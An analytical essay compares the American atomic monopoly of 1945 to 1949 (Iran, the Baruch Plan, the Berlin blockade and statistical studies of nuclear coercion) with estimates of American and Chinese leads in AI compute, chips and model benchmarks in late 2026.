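Soviet troops had occupied northern Iran during the war and were supposed to leave by 2 March 1946, but they stayed. The Iranian government complained to the United Nations with American support, and Washington sent a note of protest. The troops had left by May.

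Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum to leave Iran, but historians have not found one in the records. Stalin had reason to withdraw anyway, since the Iranian prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, had promised the Soviet Union an oil concession. Stalin could reasonably expect to get more from a friendly Iran than from an occupation that embarrassed him at the United Nations.

Iran's parliament rejected the oil agreement in 1947, and Stalin did not send the troops back. This is better evidence of Soviet caution than the original withdrawal, which the promise of oil might explain. He was similarly cautious with Turkey. In August 1946 the Soviet government demanded changes to the treaty governing the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, and moved modest forces into the region. Turkey refused with American and British support, and the Soviets dropped the matter. American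 warships were in the eastern Mediterranean that year, so conventional naval power may have mattered as much as the bomb.

### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan of June 1946 was the only major American proposal that offered to negotiate over the bomb itself. An international authority would own or control uranium mines and atomic plants everywhere, and inspect countries for secret work. No government could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

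The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with governments banning atomic weapons and destroying those they had before discussing controls. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans, under Gromyko's plan, would have had to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

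Baruch made no threat, though in July the US Navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in front of foreign observers. On 30 December the United Nations commission approved his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

The main Soviet alternative was to build a bomb. According to Holloway, the first Soviet test came twenty months after the target date the government had set in 1946, which puts the target around the beginning of 1948. So when Baruch spoke, Soviet leaders hoped to end the American monopoly in about eighteen months. They missed that date, but the forecast matters more than the delay in explaining their decision. Even if Baruch's plan had worked perfectly, American scientists would have known how to make a bomb, while Soviet scientists would not have tested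 one.

The Soviet Union would have had other reasons to refuse anyway. Stalin's government was unlikely to let foreign inspectors travel freely around the country for any purpose. Some historians also doubt that Baruch expected the Soviets to agree, since he had added tougher terms on punishment and the veto to an earlier American draft.

### Berlin, 1948 to 1949

In Berlin the Soviet Union made the demands. The Western powers agreed on 1 June 1948 to set up a West German state, and later that month they introduced a new currency in their zones. By 24 June Soviet forces had cut the roads, railways and waterways into the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. In August Stalin turned down an offer to end the blockade in exchange for talks about the currency. He wanted the plan for a West German government stopped, or at least postponed.

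The atomic monopoly had not deterred Stalin from starting the blockade. The United States came closest to making a nuclear threat on 15 July, when it announced that it would send sixty B-29 bombers to Britain. None of them could carry an atomic bomb, and Soviet intelligence probably knew this. Avey finds no change in Soviet behaviour when the bombers arrived. The Soviet leadership had already approved new anti-aircraft forces on 30 June, mainly to protect Moscow.

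Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. In return he got another foreign ministers' meeting, where his government agreed to keep the routes to Berlin open. The Western powers still created a West German state. This was the clearest Soviet defeat of the period, caused mainly by the airlift, which carried about 2.3 million tons of supplies into the city. The Western powers had also stopped trade with the Soviet zone, which hurt its industry.

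The bomb may still help explain why the airlift succeeded. Soviet forces did not shoot at the transport aircraft or jam their radar, and Soviet officers continued to manage the air routes with Western officers. The Soviets also left gaps in the ground blockade. In October 1948 American intelligence thought western Berlin still got most of what it needed through trade with the East. Stalin could have applied much more pressure, but only by accepting a greater risk of war.

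Avey attributes some of this restraint to the bomb but admits there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when deciding what to do about Berlin. They had other reasons to avoid a war with the United States, including its ability to mobilise a much larger economy. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, classify Berlin as a case of deterrence because the United States aimed to prevent further Soviet action. Even if the bomb did restrain Stalin, it was the airlift that made the blockade pointless.

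### Did the bomb make agreement harder?

Gar Alperovitz gave the best-known account of American "atomic diplomacy" in a 1965 book of that name. He argued that Truman and his advisers expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union more manageable, especially in Eastern Europe, and that this influenced the decision to use the bomb against Japan. Truman had delayed the Potsdam conference, and Alperovitz thought he was waiting for the first test.

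Holloway, following the historian Barton Bernstein, accepts part of this. He thinks Truman used the bomb mainly to make Japan surrender, and that the hoped-for advantage over Stalin was a secondary reason that confirmed the decision. The disagreement is about what American leaders intended. Even if Alperovitz is entirely right about their hopes, the London meeting disappointed them.

Holloway argues that the bomb made Stalin more careful about using force but less willing to compromise, which made relations even worse than they would otherwise have been. Both effects fit the record reasonably well. Stalin avoided a clash over Hokkaido, Iran and the Berlin air corridors, where it might have led to fighting. He could refuse to compromise over Romania and the Baruch Plan without that risk.

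Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko went further in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), arguing that the bomb made lasting cooperation practically impossible. Stalin would not accept permanent inferiority or foreign inspection, and no American president could easily share atomic secrets with a government that was stealing them. News of a Soviet atomic spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, four months before Baruch spoke, and made compromise harder to defend in Washington.

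Craig and Radchenko explain well why atomic control failed, but their argument is less convincing for the Cold War as a whole. The quarrel over Poland began before Hiroshima, and neither side could easily accept a Germany allied with the other. Holloway's more modest claim is easier to support. If he is right, the bomb hurt the United States in some negotiations, because Stalin might have conceded more to a country he did not suspect of trying to frighten him.

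### What the bomb may have prevented

Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* that a weapon suited to deterrence may be useless for extracting political concessions. They treat deterrence, which means dissuading someone from acting, as fundamentally different from "compellence", which means forcing a change in what someone is already doing or has.

There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared the bomb, whatever they said in public. Gromyko recalled that the General Staff worried about what the Americans could do to Soviet cities with only 10 or 15 bombs. Stalin told an interviewer in 1946 that atomic bombs could frighten only people with weak nerves, but in 1950 he worried privately that a few could destroy Moscow. After the Soviet test, he said that if the test had come a year or eighteen months later, the Americans might have "tested" a bomb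 on the Soviet Union.

It is much harder to show that this fear prevented an invasion of Western Europe, because no one has found a Soviet decision to launch one. The Soviet Union was exhausted, and even a successful invasion would have started a long war with the United States. Stalin also seems to have doubted that the Americans would attack first, partly because their small atomic stockpile could not win a war by itself.

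Korea offers partial evidence that the American atomic monopoly was not the main thing holding Stalin back, because he did not become bolder as soon as it ended. On 24 September 1949, nearly four weeks after the Soviet test, his government told the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung not to attack the South. Stalin changed his mind the following January. Holloway thinks the Communist victory in China mattered more to this change than the Soviet bomb, since the Soviet Union had only just produced enough plutonium for its third bomb.

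The bomb had a clearer effect on the Americans themselves. Holloway argues that it gave them the confidence to promise, in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, to defend Western Europe when they had few troops there. The atomic monopoly may therefore have helped the United States more in its relations with its allies than in its bargaining with the Soviet Union.

### Why not attack first?

While the United States had a monopoly on the bomb, some Americans discussed attacking the Soviet Union before it caught up. Groves wrote soon after the war that a ruthlessly realistic United States would not allow any country outside a firm alliance to build atomic weapons, and would destroy that country's capacity to make them. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for a time that the West should threaten war, if necessary, to make the Soviet Union accept international control.

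Russell's idea would have given the Baruch Plan the threat it lacked. But the threat would have been hard to believe in 1946, when the United States had few usable bombs. Even in 1949, American planners did not expect an atomic attack to defeat the Soviet Union or keep its army out of Western Europe, the region American policy was meant to protect.

NSC 68, the policy paper of April 1950, rejected preventive war partly for this reason. It also held that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators in a broadcast that September, and soon afterwards the Air Force suspended a general who had advocated it.

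Bad forecasts also made an attack seem less urgent. Officials who trusted the CIA's estimates in the summer of 1949 believed the atomic monopoly would probably last for years.

### What statistics can and can't show

Political scientists have compared large numbers of crises and threats to find out whether nuclear weapons help governments get their way. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that studies have found no effect, a limited effect or a substantial one. The results depend largely on which cases the studies include.

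Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, the leading sceptics, found in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) that nuclear states were no better than others at making successful threats. They developed the argument in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book. They used 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001 in which a government demanded a change and threatened force, and they counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand before the challenger used force.

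Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win a crisis. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal had earlier found that nuclear states tended to prevail over opponents without nuclear weapons.

| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Standoffs* | 242 pairs of challenger and target | Success rates, then a statistical model with controls | 20% success for nuclear challengers, 32% for others |
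| Kroenig | 52 pairs in crises between nuclear states | Statistical model with controls | The side with more weapons wins more often |
| Beardsley and Asal | 79 pairs in 36 crises with at least one nuclear state | Statistical model | A nuclear monopolist is more likely to prevail |

Challengers with a nuclear monopoly did even worse in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, succeeding 16 per cent of the time. These percentages are based on few cases. Nuclear states made 49 of the 242 threats, and 10 succeeded. If they had succeeded as often as other states, they would have had about 16 successes, only six more. Three of the ten successes came from a single joint ultimatum to the Bosnian Serbs in 1994. Once Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for other factors, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was no longer statistically significant. The data show no sign of a nuclear advantage,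 but they do not establish that nuclear weapons make threats less effective.

In a blog debate, Kroenig (2013) objected that the threat data produced bizarre results, such as weaker states making more successful threats. Selection may explain this. Weak governments may threaten only when they are confident of success, while a target that expects to give in to a strong government may do so before any threat is made. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for selection and got similar results, though no statistical test can fully rule it out.

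They objected that roughly 85 per cent of the crises in the data Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. They also objected that the data count the Gulf War of 1991 as an American victory, even though the threat failed and the United States had to fight.

The two main studies provide less evidence about 1945 to 1949 than their sample sizes suggest. *Standoffs* lists no American threat from those years. Kroenig's main sample includes only cases where both sides had nuclear weapons, so it excludes the American monopoly, although he reports the same pattern in a wider sample of all states. Beardsley and Asal's question is closer to the American position, but a nuclear state can win a crisis without any nuclear threat. Berlin could therefore count as a victory for the nuclear monopolist even though the airlift was the main reason for it.

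In *Tempting Fate*, Paul Avey examines why countries without nuclear weapons so often stand up to countries that have them. He counts 16 wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, and 19 in which neither side had nuclear weapons. These totals can't show whether a nuclear monopoly makes war more or less likely, because nuclear states tend to be powerful countries with more disputes to fight over.

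Avey's explanation is more useful for this period. He argues that a non-nuclear state can challenge a nuclear one as long as the nuclear state would lose more than it gained by using the bomb. A weak country can fight a limited war because it poses little danger, but a strong one, such as the Soviet Union, has to be much more careful, since its army could do enough damage to make a nuclear response worthwhile. Stalin's conduct in Berlin fits this argument, though Avey chose the case to examine his theory and relied partly on general Soviet views of the bomb.

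Downes and Glaser found only ten actual nuclear threats since 1945 that demanded a change, and three of them succeeded. The United States made only one of these during its nuclear monopoly, when it demanded Japan's surrender in August 1945, and it made none against the Soviet Union in those years.

Their list could miss a concession that a frightened government made before anyone threatened it. Downes and Glaser think historians would have noticed such an important concession, and they know of no example. Stalin's retreat over Hokkaido may be the closest example from these years, but the American fleet off Japan explains it at least as well as the bomb does.

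## How large are AI leads in late 2026?

The United States has acquired about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China since 2022. Yet on one broad index in December 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model matched a score that an American model had reached three months earlier. On some other tests, the gap was six months or more. The gaps between the leading American companies are smaller.

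### Where the chips are

Compute is the processing capacity of the chips used to train and run AI models. The research group Epoch AI measures it in equivalents of the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Its *Geopolitics of AI* gives an estimate from 27 October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 was in the United States and about 10 per cent was in China, including chips China made itself.

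The American share for the first half of 2026 alone was 78 per cent, according to a Taiwanese news report (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The same report puts China's share at 18 per cent if every chip counts equally. The average AI chip in China therefore has about half the performance of the average chip elsewhere, partly because American export controls keep the best chips out of China.

These figures come mainly from customs records. Firms in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most chips cross a border before they reach a data centre. An older method is to list known clusters of chips. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* used this method to estimate that the United States had 74 per cent of the world's AI compute in May 2025, but the list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the total. Both estimates use data from Epoch AI, but they rest on different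 evidence, so their agreement on roughly three-quarters is reassuring.

Lists of known sites are less reliable for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds, because there is little public information about the country's computing infrastructure. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that China had three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres open or under construction in July 2026. The listed sites represented only about 27 per cent of deployed compute, so the list is weak evidence about smaller ones. The gap between large American and Chinese sites can be very wide. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

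### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling is the best-studied gap in the records. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, about a third of the compute in the country. It made two estimates, one from reports of chips leaving legal supply chains and one from evidence of resale inside China, and the results overlapped substantially.

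Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling of AI chips into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites a separate estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in those two years, although this doesn't account for the chips' performance.

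The range of smuggling estimates is wide enough to change the American lead noticeably. According to Epoch AI, Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. That implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. If the median smuggling estimate was a third of Chinese compute, China had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents from other sources. The table adds each smuggling estimate to that figure and assumes the United States had 75 per cent of the world total.

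| Smuggled into China by end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | All compute in China | Chinese share of world | American compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.6 million | 8% | 9 |
| 660,000 | 2.0 million | 10% | 7.5 |
| 1.6 million | 2.9 million | 15% | 5 |

Even the highest estimate leaves the United States with five times as much compute as China.

More chips may soon enter China legally. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Beijing had let some in but had not approved large-scale imports, so Chinese policy was restricting supply as well. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, with more memory. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that world AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the world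 had around 60 million H100-equivalents by late 2026, and the Hong Kong stock would raise China's share by about 1 percentage point.

Rented chips are harder to count. A Chinese company can rent a data centre in another country and train a model there, but customs records assign those chips to the host country, and the smuggling estimates cover only chips physically in China. Chinese developers can therefore use more compute than China's national share, but how much more is hard to estimate because rental contracts are private.

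### Who makes the chips?

China would be much further behind if it had to rely on its own chips. Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The White House report found that developers in China had trained almost all their models on American hardware.

American companies design most of these chips but depend on other countries to make them. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* identifies several bottlenecks, and Epoch AI tracks three scarce components:

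- **Chip-making machines:** ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.
- **Fabrication:** TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips.
- **Packaging:** TSMC also joins the processors to their memory in a scarce process called CoWoS.
- **Memory:** AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korean companies.

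The United States can restrict exports of Nvidia's designs, but a conflict over Taiwan would cut off American buyers too. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China was 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor supply chain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* points out that China also controls a bottleneck in critical minerals, which Nvidia's suppliers need.

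A company's headquarters can also be a poor guide to where its work takes place. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements. Companies based in Switzerland are linked to nine of them, but only one takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while Vietnam hosts four. A government does not necessarily control the activities its country hosts or those its companies are linked to.

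None of these bottlenecks is easy to replace quickly. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (May 2026) found that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of compute, and that new factories take years to build. Even a well-funded government may therefore be unable to buy a larger share of compute in the short run.

### Money and researchers

Private investors put $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of nearly 12 to 1. This ratio exaggerates the American advantage, because the Chinese state pays for much of the country's technology. The White House report cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending on AI in 2025. Adding that to the Chinese total reduces the ratio to about 1.7 to 1.

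The lower ratio is also misleading, because it mixes figures from two years and leaves out both American public spending and what large listed companies such as Google and Microsoft spend on their own data centres. Since much AI spending goes on chips, the sevenfold difference in compute is probably a better guide to the gap in resources. Revenue also points to a large gap. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

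China leads in top AI researchers by at least one measure. About 37 per cent of them work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The result depends on who counts as "top". A ranking from The Economist, reproduced in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), uses the workplaces of first authors at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. This method misses researchers whose employers keep their work secret, which the companies with the strongest models have good reason to do.

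| | Date | American figure | Chinese figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute acquired since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% of world | About 10% of world | 7 |
| AI compute produced (Nvidia and Huawei) | 2026 | 100 | Less than 4 | More than 25 |
| Private investment | 2024 | $109 billion | $9.3 billion | 12 |
| AI revenue (two American firms, six Chinese) | October 2026 | 100 | About 10 | 10 |
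| Top researchers, by employer | July 2026 | 32% of world | 37% of world | 0.9 |

### Measuring a lag in months

Researchers compare models' abilities using benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. They usually compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with proprietary ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best proprietary ones are American, so this comparison also roughly measures how far China trails the United States. It overstates the lag if a Chinese company has a better model that it does not let people download.

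The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the follower's score on a benchmark.
2. Find the first day on which one of the leader's models reached that score.
3. Count the days between that date and the follower's release.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this to Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model scored 337 on the Progress Index, a scale that the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over several years. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days.

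By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. A lag measured this way grows by a day each day, then drops when the follower releases something better. If a follower is always 64 days behind at release and releases a new model every 90 days, its lag will rise from 64 to 154 days in each cycle and average 109 days. Headlines about the follower's new model will tend to give the lowest figure.

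The lag varies considerably in Raschka's other results. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and the earlier Kimi K3 was 95. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026 and was 175 days behind. China was therefore about three months ahead of the United States in models that anyone could download.

A lag can also be measured only after the trailing side has caught up to a given score. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on 3 December, 31 points above Kimi. Nobody knows yet whether a Chinese model will take more or less than 93 days to reach 368.

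### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag of open-weight models behind the best proprietary ones at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The May figure is for the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 matched the best proprietary models of six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

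The measured lag seems to depend as much on whether the test questions are secret as on their subject. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten where they are private. Developers can practise on public questions, and copies of the answers may end up in the training data. Any developer can do this, but a follower that needs to look competitive has more reason to. The private tests probably better predict how a model will do on unfamiliar work, although this comparison is older than Raschka's.

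A different problem is that a benchmark can hide a lead once it is saturated, meaning that most models have effectively solved it (RedMonk 2026). Suppose the leader's January model scores 97 per cent, and its much stronger July model scores the same because the remaining questions are faulty. A follower that scores 97 per cent in August appears to have caught up, though it may be no better than the leader's January model.

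Researchers therefore have to keep changing tests, which leads to conflicting estimates. SemiAnalysis uses different benchmarks for each period and sets the period's best result to 100. By that method, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and matches DeepSeek V3 with an older model, Claude 3 Opus, which makes the lag 9.8 months. It puts the lag for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in mid-2026, at 3.4 months.

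A lag can also be converted into a ratio. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take skilled people. Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If task lengths doubled every three months, the same lag would mean a ratio of 2.8, so the difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant.

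| Estimate | Date | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | METR task lengths | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Mid-2026 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
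| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | After January 2025 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | After January 2025 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Mozilla finds that task lengths are doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months, and if that continued the gap would close. But Epoch AI's average lag rose between October 2025 and May 2026. A few releases can change either result, so neither is good evidence of a lasting trend.

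The best Chinese open-weight models appear to be three to four months behind on broad indices and perhaps six to ten months behind on specialised or private tests.

### Copying and unreleased models

A follower can shorten its lag by copying the leader's outputs, a method called distillation. The follower sends many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce good answers in the first place. The copy may do well on questions like those it learned from and worse on others, which could help explain why lags are longer on private tests.

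Distillation requires access to the leader's model, and companies do not release all their models. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave a preview only to selected organisations because it worried about cyberattacks. Raschka notes that companies may have reached his scores earlier with private models.

Private models could make the true lag longer or shorter than the public lag of 64 days. Suppose Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 for 60 days before releasing it, and Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro for 30 days before publishing its weights. The true lag would be 64 + 60 − 30, or 94 days. If Moonshot had waited longer than Anthropic, the true lag would be less than 64 days. American companies probably hold models back longer, since they have stronger models to worry about and fewer close competitors, but this is hard to check from outside.

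### How can a sevenfold lead in compute be worth so few months?

If Chinese compute grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world total, it would take about 20 months to reach the present American level, which is 7.2 times as high. This lag in compute is several times as long as most estimates of the lag in models.

Part of the explanation is that a country does not use all its chips to train one model. American companies compete with each other, and they use many of their chips to serve customers and run experiments. Suppose one country has 70 units of compute, divided equally among five companies. If each company uses a tenth of its share to train its best model, each model gets 1.4 units. Suppose another country has 10 units, and one company gets 3 of them and uses two-fifths of its share to train its best model. That model gets 1.2 units, nearly as much, although its country has only a seventh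 as much compute.

Followers can also learn what works from published research and experienced hires, and so avoid expensive failures. Training methods become more efficient over time, so matching an old result takes less compute than achieving it first did. Efficiency gains alone cannot explain how quickly followers catch up, since the compute needed would have to fall sevenfold in three or four months. Concentrating chips on a few models, renting chips abroad and copying the leader's outputs probably all help.

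The extra American compute is useful even if it does not produce a long lead in test scores. If two models are equally good and need the same compute to run, a country with seven times the compute can run seven times as many copies. It can serve more customers, give each problem more computing time and try more ideas for the next model, but a single model's benchmark score measures almost none of this.

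### The leading companies

The American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The count covers only chips from five large makers, so it leaves out some smaller Chinese makers.

Google had about 25 per cent of the world's compute, and the other four companies had 46 per cent between them. The largest of those four must have had at least a quarter of that, or 11.5 per cent, so Google's lead over the next company was at most about 2.2 to one.

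These shares count chips by owner, but most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major company focused on AI development that owned most of its compute. Google's one-quarter share therefore includes chips that its customers use, possibly to train models that compete with its own.

The gap between the companies' models is small too. According to Mozilla, only three points separated the top five models on the Intelligence Index on 1 September 2026, and all but the fifth were closed.

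By Raschka's figures, the second-placed company was at most 93 days behind Anthropic on 3 December. Anthropic had the highest public score that day, and Moonshot had reached a level that Anthropic first reached 93 days earlier. The second-placed company must have scored at least as well as Moonshot, so it could not have been further behind. This limit applies only to released models. If the second-placed company had a stronger unreleased model, it could have been level with Anthropic or ahead.

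## How would a plausible AI lead compare with the margins of 1945?

As a share of the world total, the American lead in AI compute is larger than any economic lead the United States had in 1945. The lead in AI models is only a few months, much shorter than the four-year atomic monopoly. A few months could still matter a lot if AI improves fast enough, provided the leader can stop others from copying its models.

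### The margins side by side

Few people have put numbers on future AI leads. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, thinks Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), describes an undated scenario he finds plausible, in which AI raises the American share of world output from about 25 per cent to about 70.

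In the table, duration means how long the next country takes to reach the level the leader held on the date given. For gold, the table instead gives the time until the American share fell below half, because no other country has ever held as much as the United States did in 1945. Cells are empty where no reliable figure exists.

| Lead | Date | Share of world total | Ratio to next country | Duration |
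|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output at PPP | 1945 | 30–35% | About 4 | About 28 years |
| Output at market exchange rates | 1945 | 40–47% | About 5 (Britain) | |
| Manufacturing | 1947 | 49% | 4 | |
| Monetary gold | 1945 | 58% | 8 | 13 years above half |
| Atomic bombs | 1945–1949 | 100% | | 4 years and 6 weeks |
| AI compute | October 2026 | 72% | 7 | About 20 months |
| AI chips (Nvidia and Huawei) | 2026 | | More than 25 | At least 10 years (forecast) |
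| AI models, broad tests | December 2026 | | | 3–4 months |
| AI models, specialised or private tests | 2025–2026 | | | 6–10 months |
| AI models | Forecast | | | Up to 9 months |
| American output after an AI boom | Scenario | About 70% | | |

The 28-year figure for output comes from Maddison's series, in which the Soviet economy reached the 1945 American level in the early 1970s. The atomic monopoly was much shorter, even though the American share of atomic weapons was 100 per cent.

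The 20-month figure for compute assumes that Chinese capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at 9 to 1 and calls it a "multiyear" lead. At the same growth rate, a ninefold gap would take 22 months to close, just under two years. If Chinese compute only doubled each year, closing the gap would take a little over three years.

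China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a much smaller figure, putting the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A 3 per cent performance gap, a three-month lag and a sevenfold difference in chips can all be true of the two countries in the same autumn.

### Turning months into capability

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the length of task AI models complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a follower *n* months behind can do tasks that are 1/2^(*n*/3.6) as long as the leader's.

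| Lag | Factor if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Factor if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 2 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 4 years and 6 weeks | About 14,000 | About 130 |

The best public models now have a time horizon of about 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. A follower seven months behind would have a horizon of about seven hours, and one as far behind as the Soviet Union was with the atomic bomb would have a horizon of about seven seconds.

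The last figure, 14,000, should not be taken too literally, because it assumes that the present pace lasts for four years, and that pace did not hold for the last four. METR (2026) found a doubling time of around seven months in its original data for 2019 to 2025, which is why the table includes that pace. The figure is also sensitive to small errors in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never moved by as much as 10 per cent. But a 10 per cent change in the 3.6-month doubling time, in either direction, would put the figure anywhere from about 6,000 to 39,000. The factor for a seven-month lag would only range from 3.4 to 4.5.

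The task lengths are less certain than the trend. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks by January 2026 and estimated the others. ErnestScribbler thinks a systematic error in the human times could move the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. This matters less when comparing two countries, because the ratio of leader to follower doesn't change if every task length is too high by the same proportion.

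A more serious problem is that AI may be improving more slowly at ordinary work than at METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some real tasks may be impossible as set, which would lower the internal figures. But Naam also found that task length inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend implied. If that continued, the factors in the middle column would be too high for real work.

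Epoch AI found that AI progress had clearly accelerated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have accelerated as much in work that is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

### Why task length is not power

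The same proportional increase in task length can represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For the models, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A fourfold increase could be a minor improvement or a major one, depending on the starting length.

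What the leader can do with longer tasks also matters. A follower whose model can handle seven hours of work might divide a 27-hour job into four parts and pay people to check how they fit together. That won't work for some jobs, but for many others it will get the job done, only more slowly and at greater expense.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in a leading model is supposed to become military domination. Task length doesn't measure any of the factors that Bauschard says arguments about an AI race tend to leave out, including manufacturing, energy, minerals, engineering talent, logistics and alliances.

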